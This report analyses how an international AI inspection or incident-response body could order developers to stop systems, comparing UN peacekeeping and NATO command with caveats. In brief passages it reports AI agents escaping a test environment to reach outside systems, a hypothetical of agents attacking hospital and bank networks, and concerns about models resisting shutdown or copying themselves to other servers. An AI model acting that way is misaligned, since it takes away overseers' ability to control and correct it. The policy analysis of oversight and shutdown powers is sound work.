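# Authority and command for an international AI inspection or incident-response body

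## The problem: giving orders to developers who keep control of their systems

States would set up an international AI inspection or incident-response body to examine powerful AI systems and to act when one of them causes harm across borders. As of December 2026, no such body exists, and no international official can order an AI developer to admit inspectors, stop a model or take part in an emergency response. Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission have called for a possible oversight body.

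If states create an international AI inspection or incident-response body, developers will probably go on running their own systems, and governments will keep their legal power over developers. The body's orders would then work only if others carried them out.

### From the body to the machines

Suppose a developer in country A runs several hundred AI agents, programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks on computers without a person directing each step. Some of them begin breaking into hospital and bank computers in country B. Officials in B can unplug the damaged machines and block part of the traffic, but they cannot reach the agents, which run on servers in A that the developer rents from a data-centre company. B's police have no power there. The international body wants the agents stopped but has no access to the servers either, so its director asks the government of A to step in.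 That government orders the developer to act, and the developer's engineers halt the agents themselves or get the data-centre company to cut them off.

This can fail at every handover. The government of A may deny that the agents came from its territory, accept that they did but deny that the damage amounts to an emergency, or simply refuse. A is also likely to be the United States or China, where the leading developers are. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that the United States has no incentive to accept international limits on its AI industry when it can regulate at home, and that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential training processes and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The paper was written in March 2026, before a summer of break-ins by AI agents, so its political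 assessment may be out of date.

A government that wants to give a developer orders may have no law that allows it. California, home to several of the largest developers, cannot currently order the shutdown of a model, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state's Government Operations Agency recommended such a power in November 2026, as the Governor of California announced in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), but the legislature would have to enact it. A federal bill with a similar aim was still in committee in late November. The federal government does already have some power over developers, and in June 2026 a US government directive made Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models.

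Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it responded to that directive by switching off both models for everyone for 18 days, as Biometric Update recounted in *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. A developer can carry out an order only as precisely as its controls allow. In the hypothetical, if the developer cannot tell the agents attacking hospitals from the thousands doing ordinary work for customers, it must stop all of them or none.

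The data-centre company is a clumsy last resort. It knows which customer rents which machines but may not know which job on them is doing the damage. Its contract is with the developer, and it has no dealings with the international body. If its servers are in a third country, the government of A may have no authority over it, in which case the director has to start again with another government.

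The body would also depend largely on the company it wanted to command to find out what had happened. As Wilkinson and colleagues point out, private companies control most of the relevant data on what AI systems can do and how they fail.

### Who holds which kind of control

Military organisations distinguish full command from operational control. Full command is a state's complete authority over its own forces, and states do not hand it to an international organisation. Operational control is a narrower, delegated authority to direct forces for particular tasks, and a state can lend it. Reserved national control is the authority a state keeps when it lets an international body direct its forces, sites or companies.

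An engineer with the password to a server has hands-on control, which none of these describes. Hands-on control is the practical ability to run, change and stop a system, and it depends on credentials, skilled staff and physical access. AI developers and their data-centre operators have it. A government can have complete legal authority over a company without any hands-on control of its models. A proposal to give an international body "control" of an AI emergency could mean either operational control or hands-on control.

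The difference matters most when people use peacekeeping as a model. A peacekeeping commander directs units that states have placed under him. A battalion in the mission area reports up a chain that ends with him, and the United Nations (2019) policy on command forbids its soldiers to act on instructions from home. An AI developer's engineers would remain its employees, and the developer would keep the credentials, so the international body would be giving orders from outside the company. To follow the peacekeeping model, a developer would have to lend the body a team of engineers who answered to the body and had the access needed to stop the models. Without such an arrangement, the comparison makes an AI body look much stronger than it would be.

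National governments face the same limit. The federal bill mentioned above, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is before the U.S. House of Representatives. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown but would not give it direct access to developers' servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. The company would carry out the order, and officials would check the work afterwards. Even a state with full legal power over a developer may therefore plan to act through the developer's own staff.

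### Inspecting, shutting down and responding

Proposals often assign one body three jobs that need quite different authority.

Inspectors need a right of access to buildings, records, staff and the models themselves, including material the developer regards as secret, but an inspection produces only a finding. The usual example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) notes that the agency inspects, weighs evidence and can report to the United Nations Security Council, but has no authority to intervene or punish. Access also does not guarantee an honest finding. In California, developers choose and pay their own auditors, and a staff member at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told state senators that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships"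 with the companies. The state's advisers suggested that officials might assign auditors instead, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

Officials who order a shutdown need the authority to halt a business based on a judgement that may be wrong, so legislators attach conditions to that authority. Under the California proposal, as UA.News describes it, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that humans will lose control. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger has passed. The order would take effect at once and a court would review it afterwards, though a developer could ask a judge to suspend it. An international body would need an equivalent court, and it is not obvious which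 one could fill that role.

Responding to an incident means finding out what happened, warning the people at risk, containing the damage and restoring what broke. Much of this concerns the victims, so responders need access to the hospital's network in B as well as the developer's logs in A. They can do a good part of this work by invitation, without the power to command anyone, but they need early notice. Large developers in California now have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* (roughly, "California moves to take the AI off switch from the companies") reports that the November proposal would cut that to 48 hours, or to 24 where a catastrophe looks imminent. If an agent can cross a network in hours, responders who learn of the incident 15 days later can do little except investigate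 what happened.

The jobs can also conflict. Engineers who wipe a system to stop it quickly may destroy evidence that investigators need. To prevent this, the US bill would require a company that received an order to preserve the model's weights and operating records.

### What "shutting down" an AI system can mean

The phrase covers several actions, and different people can take them.

| Action | Who can take it | What it leaves running |
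|---|---|---|
| End a training run | The developer; the data-centre operator can force it by cutting power | Finished models, and saved copies of the one in training |
| Withdraw a model from users | The developer, and any cloud company that sells access to the model | The developer's own internal use |
| Cut a tool's network access | Whoever runs the machine that the agent works from: developer, cloud company or customer | The model, and the agent's other tools |
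| Power down chips | The data-centre operator, or the developer if it owns the site | Copies of the model on machines elsewhere |

The US bill has its own set of graduated measures. According to Anadolu Agency, a covered company would have to keep the ability to refuse new requests, restrict or end users' access, block suspicious accounts, reduce the computing power behind a model, disable single capabilities, or stop the model completely. Officials would have to match the measure to the danger. They could also require the company to move services that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version. Otherwise, stopping the model to block attackers would also cut off a hospital that relies on it.

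An order to take the wrong action can achieve nothing. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were using a model that OpenAI had not released, so withdrawing it from users would have had no effect. The US bill would have missed the incident, as Broadband Breakfast pointed out in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), because it covers systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing.

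None of these measures can recall model weights once they have left a developer's hands. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model, and an order to the developer won't stop them because the developer no longer controls that copy. According to Al Bayan, the California report accepts that models already on independent outside servers are hard to disable. It also calls for independent specialists to test shutdown procedures regularly, to confirm that a model cannot resist being switched off or copy parts of itself to other servers. Both points are reasons to act quickly, because a developer has the most power to stop a system before any of it has left the developer's machines.

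### Treaties and companies

A treaty normally creates duties only for the states that join it, not for companies. If a treaty allows inspectors to enter any large data centre, the owner can usually refuse them entry until its own state passes an implementing law, a national law that turns the treaty duty into a duty of companies and people. The Security Council also depends on states in this way. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter it can bind states and authorise force, but it relies on governments to make banks freeze accounts. The European Union is the main exception, because its institutions can address binding decisions to companies directly.

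In an emergency, a state that has promised to stop a dangerous model on request may be unable to do so in time if it has no law that lets it act. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare, in advance, treaty texts that states can adopt quickly once a crisis has changed their minds, and domestic emergency powers with fixed trigger conditions. They would also give national AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, formal duties in a crisis. Such preparations, including implementing laws, help a state obey an international body but don't make it willing to.

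### Five questions

Any arrangement for inspecting or commanding someone else's systems has to settle five questions, which can be used to compare a peacekeeping force with a chemical weapons inspectorate or a European regulator.

1. Who may look? This covers the right to enter, to see records and to question staff, and any right of the inspected party to hide things.
2. Who decides that there is a breach or an emergency? Inspectors may supply the facts while a political body, whose members have interests of their own, draws the conclusion.
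3. Who may give an order, and does it bind? A binding order is one that its addressee has a legal duty to follow. Much of what international organisations issue is a request or a recommendation.
4. Who carries it out? The answer is often someone other than the person who gave the order.
5. What follows a refusal? It might be a fine, the loss of membership, sanctions, armed force or nothing.

The AI Kill Switch Act, as introduced, answers each of these questions. Federal officials may check that a company has complied through audits, operating data and site visits. The Secretary of Homeland Security decides that an incident has occurred, on grounds such as an AI system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, or unintended conduct that causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The Secretary also gives the order, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National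 Intelligence, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), and the company must carry it out. A company that defies the order faces penalties of up to $20 million a day. The bill applies only where a company earns at least $500 million a year from the system. At the maximum penalty, a company at that threshold would lose a year's revenue from the system in 25 days, but the largest developers could hold out for much longer.

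The answers are much weaker if the head of an international body takes the Secretary's place. Inspectors would need the consent of the government of A, or a treaty right that A had already written into its own law. A council of states, including A, would probably decide whether there was an emergency. The order would bind A at most, and the developer only through A. If a great power refused to comply, no one could expect to collect a fine of $20 million a day from it. The body could refer the matter to the Security Council, where five states hold a veto. Wasil gives the example of Syria, which inspectors found had violated the ban on chemical weapons. Syria lost privileges in the organisation that oversees the ban, but tougher measures failed in the Security Council, where Russia supported Syria.

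## United Nations peacekeeping: troops lent by states that keep command

The UN has no army, so when the Security Council does agree to send soldiers somewhere, it asks governments to volunteer troops. In June 2015 the UN had 94,000 uniformed personnel from 120 countries in sixteen operations, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law. Each contingent comes with its own officers, and its government still sets its pay. Peacekeeping therefore shows what happens when an international official gives orders to people whose careers depend on someone else. An AI body that borrowed engineers from developers would be in a similar position.

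### The authority that states hand over

The rules are in the 2019 United Nations policy on authority, command and control. It replaced a policy of February 2008 and was due for review by October 2021, so anyone borrowing its wording should check for a successor first.

Orders start with the Security Council, which entrusts a mandate to the Secretary-General. The Secretary-General delegates authority to a head of mission in the field, usually a civilian. Under paragraph 40 of the policy, states that send troops transfer to the UN the authority "to use the operational capabilities" of their contingents for the tasks in the mandate. The policy calls this "UN operational authority", and its definitions limit that authority to the mandate, an agreed period and the mission area, so a head of mission in South Sudan cannot send a battalion into Congo. A state can withdraw its troops before the period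 ends if it gives "adequate prior notification", which the policy does not define further.

Under paragraph 45, the force commander, rather than the head of mission, directs the troops. He is the general in charge of the mission's soldiers and holds "UN operational command and control". He can assign tasks to battalions, to smaller units within them and to individual officers, consulting the senior officer of the national contingent "as appropriate". He needs the head of mission's agreement for major operations and for moving troops around the mission area.

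| Term in the 2019 policy | Who holds it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| UN operational authority | The Secretary-General and, through him, the head of mission | Issuing operational directives within the mandate, period and area |
| UN operational command and control | The force commander | Assigning tasks, setting objectives, directing units and individuals |
| UN tactical command and control | Sector and unit commanders, when the force commander delegates it | Detailed and usually local direction of movements and activities |
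| Administrative control | The senior officer of each national contingent | Personnel, supply and other non-operational matters |

None of these is full command. The 2008 United Nations policy stated that contributing states kept "full and exclusive strategic level command and control" of their people and equipment. The 2019 text omits that statement, but states still pay their soldiers, discipline them and can bring them home. In 2008 the force commander needed approval from UN Headquarters before he could give part of a contingent a separate task. Under the 2019 rules he only has to consult the contingent's commander.

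A UN force commander can have a battalion under his command but lack the means to move it. The mission's director of support, a civilian, assigns work to transport helicopters, engineers and medical units, whichever country lent them. The force commander has sole say only over combat units such as attack helicopters. Missions must therefore settle in advance how to release transport and other support at short notice. An AI response team would similarly need to agree in advance with whoever controls the credentials and data-centre access it depends on.

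### What the state keeps

Paragraph 52 leaves each state "administrative control" over its troops, which covers salaries, benefits and other non-operational matters. A national contingent commander exercises this control inside the mission area and must not let it interfere with operations. The force commander also consults this officer about tasks, so in practice the same person is involved in both administration and operations.

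A soldier who receives an instruction from home must not act on it (paragraph 53) and must report it immediately to the UN chain of command. If the instruction conflicts with UN orders, the mission informs UN Headquarters, where officials take it up with the government "as required". The UN thus relies on soldiers to report the government that employs them, promotes them and can court-martial them. Under a similar rule, an engineer on loan from an AI developer would have to decide whether to report their employer.

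Governments also have a legitimate way to object. Paragraph 54 of the policy covers "a military employment issue", a difference between how the UN wants to use a unit and how the country's doctrine would use it. The dispute may concern the unit's tasks, where it is stationed or the rules for using force. The contingent commander must raise it first with the force commander and then with the head of mission. If they cannot settle it, the contingent commander may take it to his own government, which may discuss it with the UN's head of peace operations. The force commander can also refer the dispute to UN headquarters in New York.

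This procedure has no deadline, and the paragraph does not specify whether the unit must carry out the disputed order in the meantime. A government that dislikes an order can therefore follow the rules and still prolong the talks until it is too late to carry the order out.

### When a contingent refuses

The UN can complain to the contributing country's government, negotiate with it, or send its soldiers home, but it cannot punish the soldiers. Under the 2019 policy, the contributing country has the right to investigate misconduct by its troops and is responsible for any sanction. The UN may make preliminary inquiries, and may run its own investigation if the country fails to open one in time. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law explains that each state names an officer in its contingent as the national head of military police. The force commander learns what punishments the contingent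 has imposed and, if he finds them too light, can raise the matter with the contingent's commander or the government.

The UN's strongest measure against soldiers who refuse orders is to send them home, but this leaves a gap in the mission until another government volunteers replacements. The soldiers also return to a government that may have told them to refuse. An AI body would be worse off, because few engineers know how to stop a particular developer's systems, and by dismissing them the body would lose the only people able to carry out its order.

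### Somalia, 1993

The UN force in Somalia in 1993 had a Turkish commander, General Çevik Bir, and contingents from more than twenty countries. In June, Somali gunmen killed 24 Pakistani peacekeepers. The Security Council authorised action against those responsible, and the force began to hunt the faction leader it blamed, Mohamed Farah Aidid. Italy, the former colonial power in much of the country, disagreed and preferred to negotiate.

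On 2 July gunmen killed three Italian soldiers near a checkpoint in Mogadishu. The Italian commander, General Bruno Loi, negotiated his troops' return to the area instead of retaking it by force. UN officials accused him of consulting Rome before carrying out UN orders and asked Italy to replace him. Italy refused, demanded a larger say in running the operation and threatened to move its troops out of the capital. Loi stayed in command until September, and the Italians left Mogadishu for positions further north.

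Like Italy, the United States limited UN command of its troops in Somalia, and it kept its main combat units outside the UN chain of command altogether. A UN commission of inquiry concluded in 1994 that the force commander had not effectively controlled several contingents, because they kept seeking orders from home before carrying out his.

When Italy disobeyed, it had a serious argument that the manhunt was turning a relief operation into a war. Under today's rules, it could have taken that argument to UN headquarters through paragraph 54, and nobody there could have forced it to give way.

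### Rwanda, 1994

Belgium withdrew its troops from Rwanda without refusing any orders. The UN had about 2,500 soldiers there under a Canadian general, Roméo Dallaire, and the Belgian contingent of some 440 was among the best equipped. On 7 April 1994, as the genocide began, Rwandan soldiers killed ten Belgian paratroopers whom the mission had sent to protect the prime minister. Within a week the Belgian government decided to bring the whole contingent home.

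On 11 April Belgian troops left a school in Kigali, the École Technique Officielle, where about 2,000 people had taken refuge. Soldiers and militiamen killed most of them soon afterwards. The last Belgian peacekeepers left the country around 20 April, and the next day the Security Council voted to cut the force to 270. Ghana kept soldiers in Kigali throughout.

The UN concedes in writing that a state has the right to withdraw its troops if it gives adequate notice. That condition would have done little for the people in the school, since Belgium decided to withdraw and did so in less than two weeks. After the withdrawal, Dallaire could still give orders, but he commanded far fewer soldiers.

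### A second line of command

Twenty years after those cases, *Evaluation of the implementation and results of protection of civilians mandates* (2014), by the UN's internal auditors, the Office of Internal Oversight Services, examined how the system worked day to day. It covered eight of the nine missions that the Security Council had instructed to protect civilians. The evaluators sent each mission a questionnaire and held 170 interviews, including with UN staff, host governments, troop contributors and all five permanent members of the Council. They also counted 507 incidents involving civilians in the Secretary-General's reports to the Council from 2010 to 2013.

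Missions reported an immediate response in 101 of the 507 cases, or 20 per cent. The rate was 68 per cent in Abyei, an area that Sudan and South Sudan both claim, and below 10 per cent in Haiti and South Sudan. The evaluators listed the ten deadliest attacks separately. Each killed at least 100 people, and the worst killed about 600. Missions did not report responding during any of these ten attacks.

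The 20 per cent figure counts only the responses that missions reported, so it may miss some, and it does not measure how often troops obeyed orders. In most of the incidents, no peacekeepers were at the scene before the attack ended, and their absence does not necessarily mean that they refused an order. The cases where peacekeepers were present are more informative. They helped local forces, escorted people to safety or sheltered them in UN bases, but they almost never used force, although every mandate authorised it. Only four missions said they had ever fired a warning shot, and only three had ever fired a shot meant to kill.

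The evaluators gave "a de facto dual line of command" as one reason. Interviewees from governments, UN Headquarters and the missions consistently told them that some states had imposed written or unwritten caveats that in effect ruled out using force. When the mission gave commanders in the field an order, they routinely asked their capitals for advice and followed it even where it contradicted the force commander. Several commanders, including some from a country that other interviewees had named, confirmed this to the evaluators.

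Missions also failed in their duty to report. The UN Office of Internal Oversight Services found no sign that they had told the Security Council when a unit failed to carry out the force commander's order, or had even mentioned it in their routine situation reports to Headquarters. Mission officers reportedly preferred "harmonious relations" with the contingents, whose cooperation they would still need the next day.

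In its draft, the office recommended that missions report every such failure to Headquarters and that the Security Council be told the outcomes regularly. The UN's peacekeeping and field support departments objected. They replied that command problems were "exceedingly rare" and that officials dealt with them promptly by talking to the governments concerned. They also doubted that the Council was the right place to discuss particular units' performance. In the final version, the office kept the duty to report to Headquarters but said only that the Secretary-General "may consider informing" the Council when a problem was systemic or material.

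Neither side produced a count of refused orders. The evaluators relied on interviews, which can show that a practice exists and is widely known, but not how often it happens. The departments' claim that refusals were rare is even weaker, because Headquarters could hardly count failures that missions did not report to it.

Troops also held back for reasons other than orders from home. Members of the Security Council disagreed about using force, and missions thought their troops were too few and too lightly armed. Soldiers feared prosecution if they shot someone wrongly. "There are penalties for action, but no penalties for inaction", one interviewee said. When rebels took the Congolese city of Goma in late 2012, UN leaders argued that their troops could fight only in support of the Congolese army, which had fled, although their general mandate to protect civilians would have let them act anyway.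 The mission's own leadership made that choice, and the evaluation does not trace it to any national government.

The departments argued, fairly, that the evaluation focused on force and so undervalued military work such as escorting civilians and securing an area. The evaluators themselves credited peacekeepers' presence with a large but unmeasurable deterrent effect. A contingent that would never fire a shot may still prevent attacks by being there, if the attackers don't know that it won't shoot.

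Later work made the shortage of troops and equipment a less convincing excuse. The UN Office of Internal Oversight Services' *Inspection of the performance of missions’ operational responses to Protection of Civilians* (2018) again examined how missions responded, covering four of the five largest missions with mandates to protect civilians from March 2014 to July 2017. A factsheet on the office's work by the International Peace Institute (2020), a think tank, reports a finding that challenged the common view that missions respond badly because they lack resources. The institute's longer study of accountability, International Peace Institute (2020), adds that missions have several times failed to act despite having adequate warning or troops nearby. These points suggest that more soldiers and helicopters would not have solved the problem, though they do not prove that governments told their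 troops to stay put.

### Who answers for lent troops

If lent soldiers do harm or let it happen, someone must be legally responsible. The UN has traditionally treated a peacekeeping force as one of its own organs, which would make the UN responsible. The International Law Commission, the UN body of lawyers that drafts and codifies international law, took a more conditional view in its 2011 articles on the responsibility of international organisations. The articles are not a treaty, but courts use them.

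Article 7 covers a state organ, such as a battalion, that a state places at an international organisation's disposal. The battalion's conduct counts as the organisation's own if the organisation "exercises effective control over that conduct". This depends on who in fact controlled the particular act, so a document that puts the whole battalion under UN command is not decisive. The commission chose this approach partly because states keep disciplinary power and criminal jurisdiction over the troops they lend, so the transfer is never complete.

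The Dutch courts applied the test to Srebrenica, a town in eastern Bosnia. The Security Council had declared it a safe area, and a Dutch battalion was guarding it. Bosnian Serb forces captured the town in July 1995 and killed about 8,000 men and boys. Hasan Nuhanović, an interpreter for the UN's military observers, was in the Dutch compound with his parents and younger brother. On 13 July the Dutch made the brother leave, although they had already seen signs that Serb forces were killing men. His father had permission to stay but went with him, and Serb forces killed them both.

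Nuhanović sued the Dutch state, which answered that the battalion had been under UN command. In September 2013 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled against the state. After the town fell, the Dutch government had taken part in the decisions about evacuating the battalion and the refugees, and it could have prevented the battalion from sending the men away. It therefore had effective control over that conduct. The court also accepted that a single act can be attributed to both a state and the UN, so UN control would not automatically have cleared the Netherlands.

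The state's responsibility matters a great deal to victims because the UN has immunity from national courts. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld that immunity in 2012, in a case brought by relatives of other victims. In 2019 it held the Dutch state liable to those relatives too, but for only 10 per cent of the damage, in the case of about 350 men who had been inside the compound. It set the share that low because it judged that the men would have had only a small chance of escaping the Serb forces if the battalion had let them stay.

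The test gives governments mixed incentives. A government that leaves every decision to the UN commander has a better defence in court, so the risk of liability should discourage interference. Yet the Dutch government was also liable for harm it could have prevented, and a cautious minister might decide to watch his troops more closely.

Article 7 would only partly fit AI, because it covers organs of states and organs or agents of international organisations, and a private developer's engineers are normally neither. A treaty or national law would have to settle in advance who would compensate patients if an international body ordered a shutdown and a hospital lost a service it needed.

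### Why governments hold back

The troop contributors interviewed by the UN Office of Internal Oversight Services defended their caution. They said that peacekeepers now faced more risk than their governments were willing to accept, and that prevention and political work protected people better than heavier weapons. Some thought that force was justified only in self-defence. They also disagreed about what counts as an "imminent threat of physical violence", which is often the condition for the duty to act. A force commander may therefore judge a threat to be imminent when a contingent's government does not.

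There is a democratic argument for letting states keep command. A government that sends soldiers to a distant country must explain each death to its own voters, who can remove the defence minister but have no say over the UN's force commander. Few parliaments would give a foreign general an unconditional right to risk their citizens' lives. If the UN insisted on that right, many governments would probably send no troops, and the UN cannot conscript them. A mission is better off accepting a battalion that will patrol and shelter civilians but not attack than going without one.

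Limits on how a contingent may be used are easier to defend when the force commander knows about them. For example, a commander who knows that a contingent will not fight at night can give night operations to someone else. If he finds out only when the contingent fails to act on an order, the people he meant to protect are left without protection. NATO members usually declare their limits to the commander, whereas the UN's evaluators heard about unwritten ones.

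Governments can also agree to the risk before they send troops. In March 2013 the Security Council gave the mission in Congo a brigade with authority for "targeted offensive operations" against armed groups. South Africa, Tanzania and Malawi supplied its troops knowing that they would fight. The brigade attacked the M23 rebels, who gave up later that year. The evaluators credited the clarity of the mandate above all. The three governments' consent probably mattered as much, because it gave their officers little reason to call their capitals when they received an order.

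The other brigades in Congo had not joined on those terms. Several troop-contributing countries insisted that the new brigade was a special case and that ordinary peacekeeping should not change. Some staff saw the resolution as "a smaller mandate within a larger mandate", with the mission expecting different amounts of force from different contingents. The mission's leaders answered with the slogan "One Mandate, One Mission, One Force", but doubts persisted inside the mission.

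## NATO: national limits on orders, and orders refused

NATO, the military alliance of North American and European states, also uses troops lent by governments. The UN forbids troops lent to it from acting on instructions from their own governments, but NATO accepts that governments will keep giving such instructions and tries to find out in advance what they will be.

### How authority passes to an allied commander

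The North Atlantic Council, where every member government has a seat and decisions need consensus, approves the plan for an operation and then directs its execution. Each government then transfers units to the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, the American officer who commands all NATO operations. Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025), governments attach conditions to the transfer, such as what the units may do, where and for how long. The supreme commander passes authority down to generals in the field, and nobody can delegate more than he received, so a limit set by a government applies to every commander below.

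As in UN missions, full command stays with the soldiers' own states. Governments normally hand over one of two lesser degrees of authority, defined in *AJP-01*, NATO's main statement of doctrine. A general with operational command can assign missions and move units from one subordinate to another. A general with only operational control cannot split a unit to use its parts separately. If a battalion brings its own engineers, for example, the general may not lend them to another country's battalion without their government's agreement.

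Even within these limits, a commander's orders are subject to any restrictions the lending states have set. If the two sides cannot agree, the dispute goes up the chain of command to the strategic level.

### Caveats and the red card

*Comparing Caveats*, Saideman and Auerswald's study of NATO's war in Afghanistan, describes how the restrictions work. Each contingent has an officer who holds his country's "red card". When the allied commander proposes an operation, this officer checks it against his instructions from home and can declare that his country will not take part. Some instructions prohibit an action outright, such as leaving a particular region. Others let the officer decide or require him to phone his capital first.

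Governments usually notify NATO of their written caveats but are less open about unwritten ones, which a commander may discover only when a contingent declines a task. Officers also told Saideman and Auerswald about "soft caveats", which units impose on themselves because they expect a political row at home. Governments cannot declare these to NATO because they did not issue them.

### Pristina airfield, June 1999

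In June 1999 NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia ended with an agreement that Serbian forces would leave Kosovo and a NATO-led force, KFOR, would replace them. On 11 and 12 June about 200 Russian soldiers stationed in Bosnia drove to the airfield outside Pristina, Kosovo's capital, and occupied it hours before NATO troops entered Kosovo.

General Wesley Clark, the supreme commander, wanted to keep the Russians from establishing themselves there. He told KFOR's British commander, Lieutenant-General Sir Michael Jackson, to send an air assault force to seize the airfield before the Russians arrived, according to The Independent's *General Jackson refused orders*. Once they had arrived, he ordered Jackson to block the runway. Jackson objected that the Russians were isolated and could not be reinforced by air, and that NATO had needed Russia's help to get the peace agreement. He reportedly told Clark,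 "I'm not going to start the Third World War for you."

Both generals then appealed for political support. The Spectator (1999) reported that Jackson "did not exactly refuse" but made clear that national commanders were using their red cards, first the French, then the Americans and finally the British. Clark asked Jackson's immediate superior, the American Admiral James Ellis, for helicopters, and Ellis referred the request to Washington. General Hugh Shelton, the most senior American officer, consulted his British counterpart, General Sir Charles Guthrie, and both governments declined to endorse Clark's plan.

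Wikipedia's *Incident at Pristina airport* adds that Jackson suggested using British armour, knowing that the British government would almost certainly veto it. The government let a British brigade isolate the airfield but not block the runways. Meanwhile, the United States used political pressure to restrict Russia's access to the surrounding airspace. A later agreement admitted the Russians as peacekeepers. Jackson kept his command, and We Are The Mighty's *Why a NATO general defied the Supreme Allied Commander in Kosovo* notes that nobody disciplined him.

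Much of this story comes from press reports that appeared months afterwards, and they conflict on details. The World Socialist Web Site (1999), citing the Sunday Times, dates Jackson's remark to 24 June, while most later accounts put it within a day or two of the Russians' arrival. The reports agree that Clark gave the order and that governments stopped it.

Clark was Jackson's superior, and the order came down the proper chain of command, so Clark was entitled to have it obeyed. But the helicopters and tanks he needed belonged to national governments, including his own, and they would not let him use them for this. The director of an AI body could likewise issue a valid shutdown order, only for two governments to decide the matter without him.

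Pristina is also the best argument for letting states refuse orders. Jackson thought the order risked a fight with Russian soldiers over an airfield that Russia could not reinforce. Nobody can know how the Russians would have reacted, but waiting did NATO little harm. An AI body might not be able to wait if agents were spreading from one hospital network to another.

### The Kosovo riots, March 2004

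Five years later, KFOR failed at its main job when ethnic Albanian crowds attacked Serbs, Roma and other minorities across Kosovo for two days in March 2004. The German broadcaster DW reported that they burned at least 29 churches and monasteries and more than 800 houses. Human Rights Watch's *Failure to Protect* describes how the security forces nearly collapsed and Serbs waited for hours while rioters surrounded their homes.

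KFOR had shrunk from 50,000 troops in 1999 to about 18,500, of whom only some 6,000 had combat-related duties. According to Human Rights Watch's *Kosovo’s Unresolved Status and the Role of the International Community in Kosovo*, national caveats "severely hampered" the response to the riots. Almost every contributing country had them. Some caveats limited the use of deadly force, some kept troops in one sector, and others required approval from home for certain activities. The riots broke out in several towns at once, and KFOR's commander could not freely move soldiers to where they were needed.

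The commander would have struggled even if no government had imposed a caveat, because his authority over the four regional brigades was weak. A KFOR spokesman told Human Rights Watch that the commander "cannot give brigade commanders orders" and could only offer them guidance.

Caveats also fail to explain some of the worst episodes. At the village of Svinjare, the crowd walked past the main French base, a few hundred metres away, and the French did not help the villagers. The village lay in the French-led sector, so a rule against leaving the sector could not have stopped them. A limit on force, an unwritten instruction or poor judgement by the officers there might have. The Economist's *Kosovo’s March riots. The audit of war* criticised the French, German and Italian troops but praised the Americans, Norwegians and Irish. If nearly all contributors had caveats, caveats alone cannot explain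 that difference.

Human Rights Watch acknowledged that it lacked the access to commanders and documents it needed to establish why the forces had failed. Its evidence suggests that caveats contributed, along with the shortage of combat troops and a confused handover of duties to UN police.

### Afghanistan

The evidence from Afghanistan is better because Saideman and Auerswald could trace particular delays to particular restrictions. NATO led the International Security Assistance Force there from 2003, and its commanders worked under 50 to 80 known restrictions, plus an unknown number of unstated ones.

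Germany largely confined its troops to the north of Afghanistan, although the defence minister could approve temporary exceptions. Until 2009 they could use lethal force only when an attack was under way or imminent, so they could not fire at attackers who were withdrawing. German mentors stayed behind when the Afghan battalions they trained went to fight elsewhere in the country. French mentors could go with their battalions, but only after a call to Paris. According to several Canadian officers, one French team and its Afghan battalion arrived about 24 hours late for an important operation after a mass prison break in 2008.

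German officials replied that NATO had never asked their troops to rescue an ally and that the minister could have approved such a request. Allied officials disputed this. A commander who expects a refusal may stop asking, so a count of refused requests would understate the effect of a caveat.

When Canada's General Rick Hillier commanded the whole international force in 2004, he could not overrule the colonel in charge of the Canadian contingent without calling Ottawa. The colonel often turned him down, and Hillier called the battalion "CAN'T BAT", a pun on its NATO abbreviation, CANBAT. He frequently used other countries' troops instead.

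### Why some governments restrict their troops more

Saideman and Auerswald argue that the limits a government puts on the use of its troops, known as caveats, depend mainly on who has to agree before it sends them. In a coalition government, the less willing parties demand conditions in return for their votes, and those conditions are hard to remove later because all the parties must agree again. A president, or a prime minister whose party governs alone, can decide without that bargaining, so caveats depend on the leader or on the officer given the decision.

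They tested this with about 85 interviews with senior officials and officers, including more than 30 Canadians, 15 Germans and 10 French. They also rated the caveats of the 16 countries with more than 500 troops in Afghanistan in December 2009, looking mostly at geographic restrictions and limits on offensive operations.

| Type of government, as the study groups them | Tight | Medium | Medium, then loose | Loose |
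|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition | Belgium, Germany, Italy, Turkey | Netherlands, Norway, Sweden | | Denmark |
| Presidential, single-party or minority | Romania, Spain | Australia | Canada, France | Poland, United Kingdom, United States |

The grouping makes the theory look a little stronger than it is. Turkey has been under single-party rule since 2002, before NATO took over the mission, while Australia had a coalition until 2007. If the two countries are swapped, each row has three countries with tight caveats. The rows still differ in the number of countries with loose caveats, since Denmark is the only coalition government among them and the other row has five. Coalitions seldom gave their troops loose caveats, but other governments could be just as restrictive.

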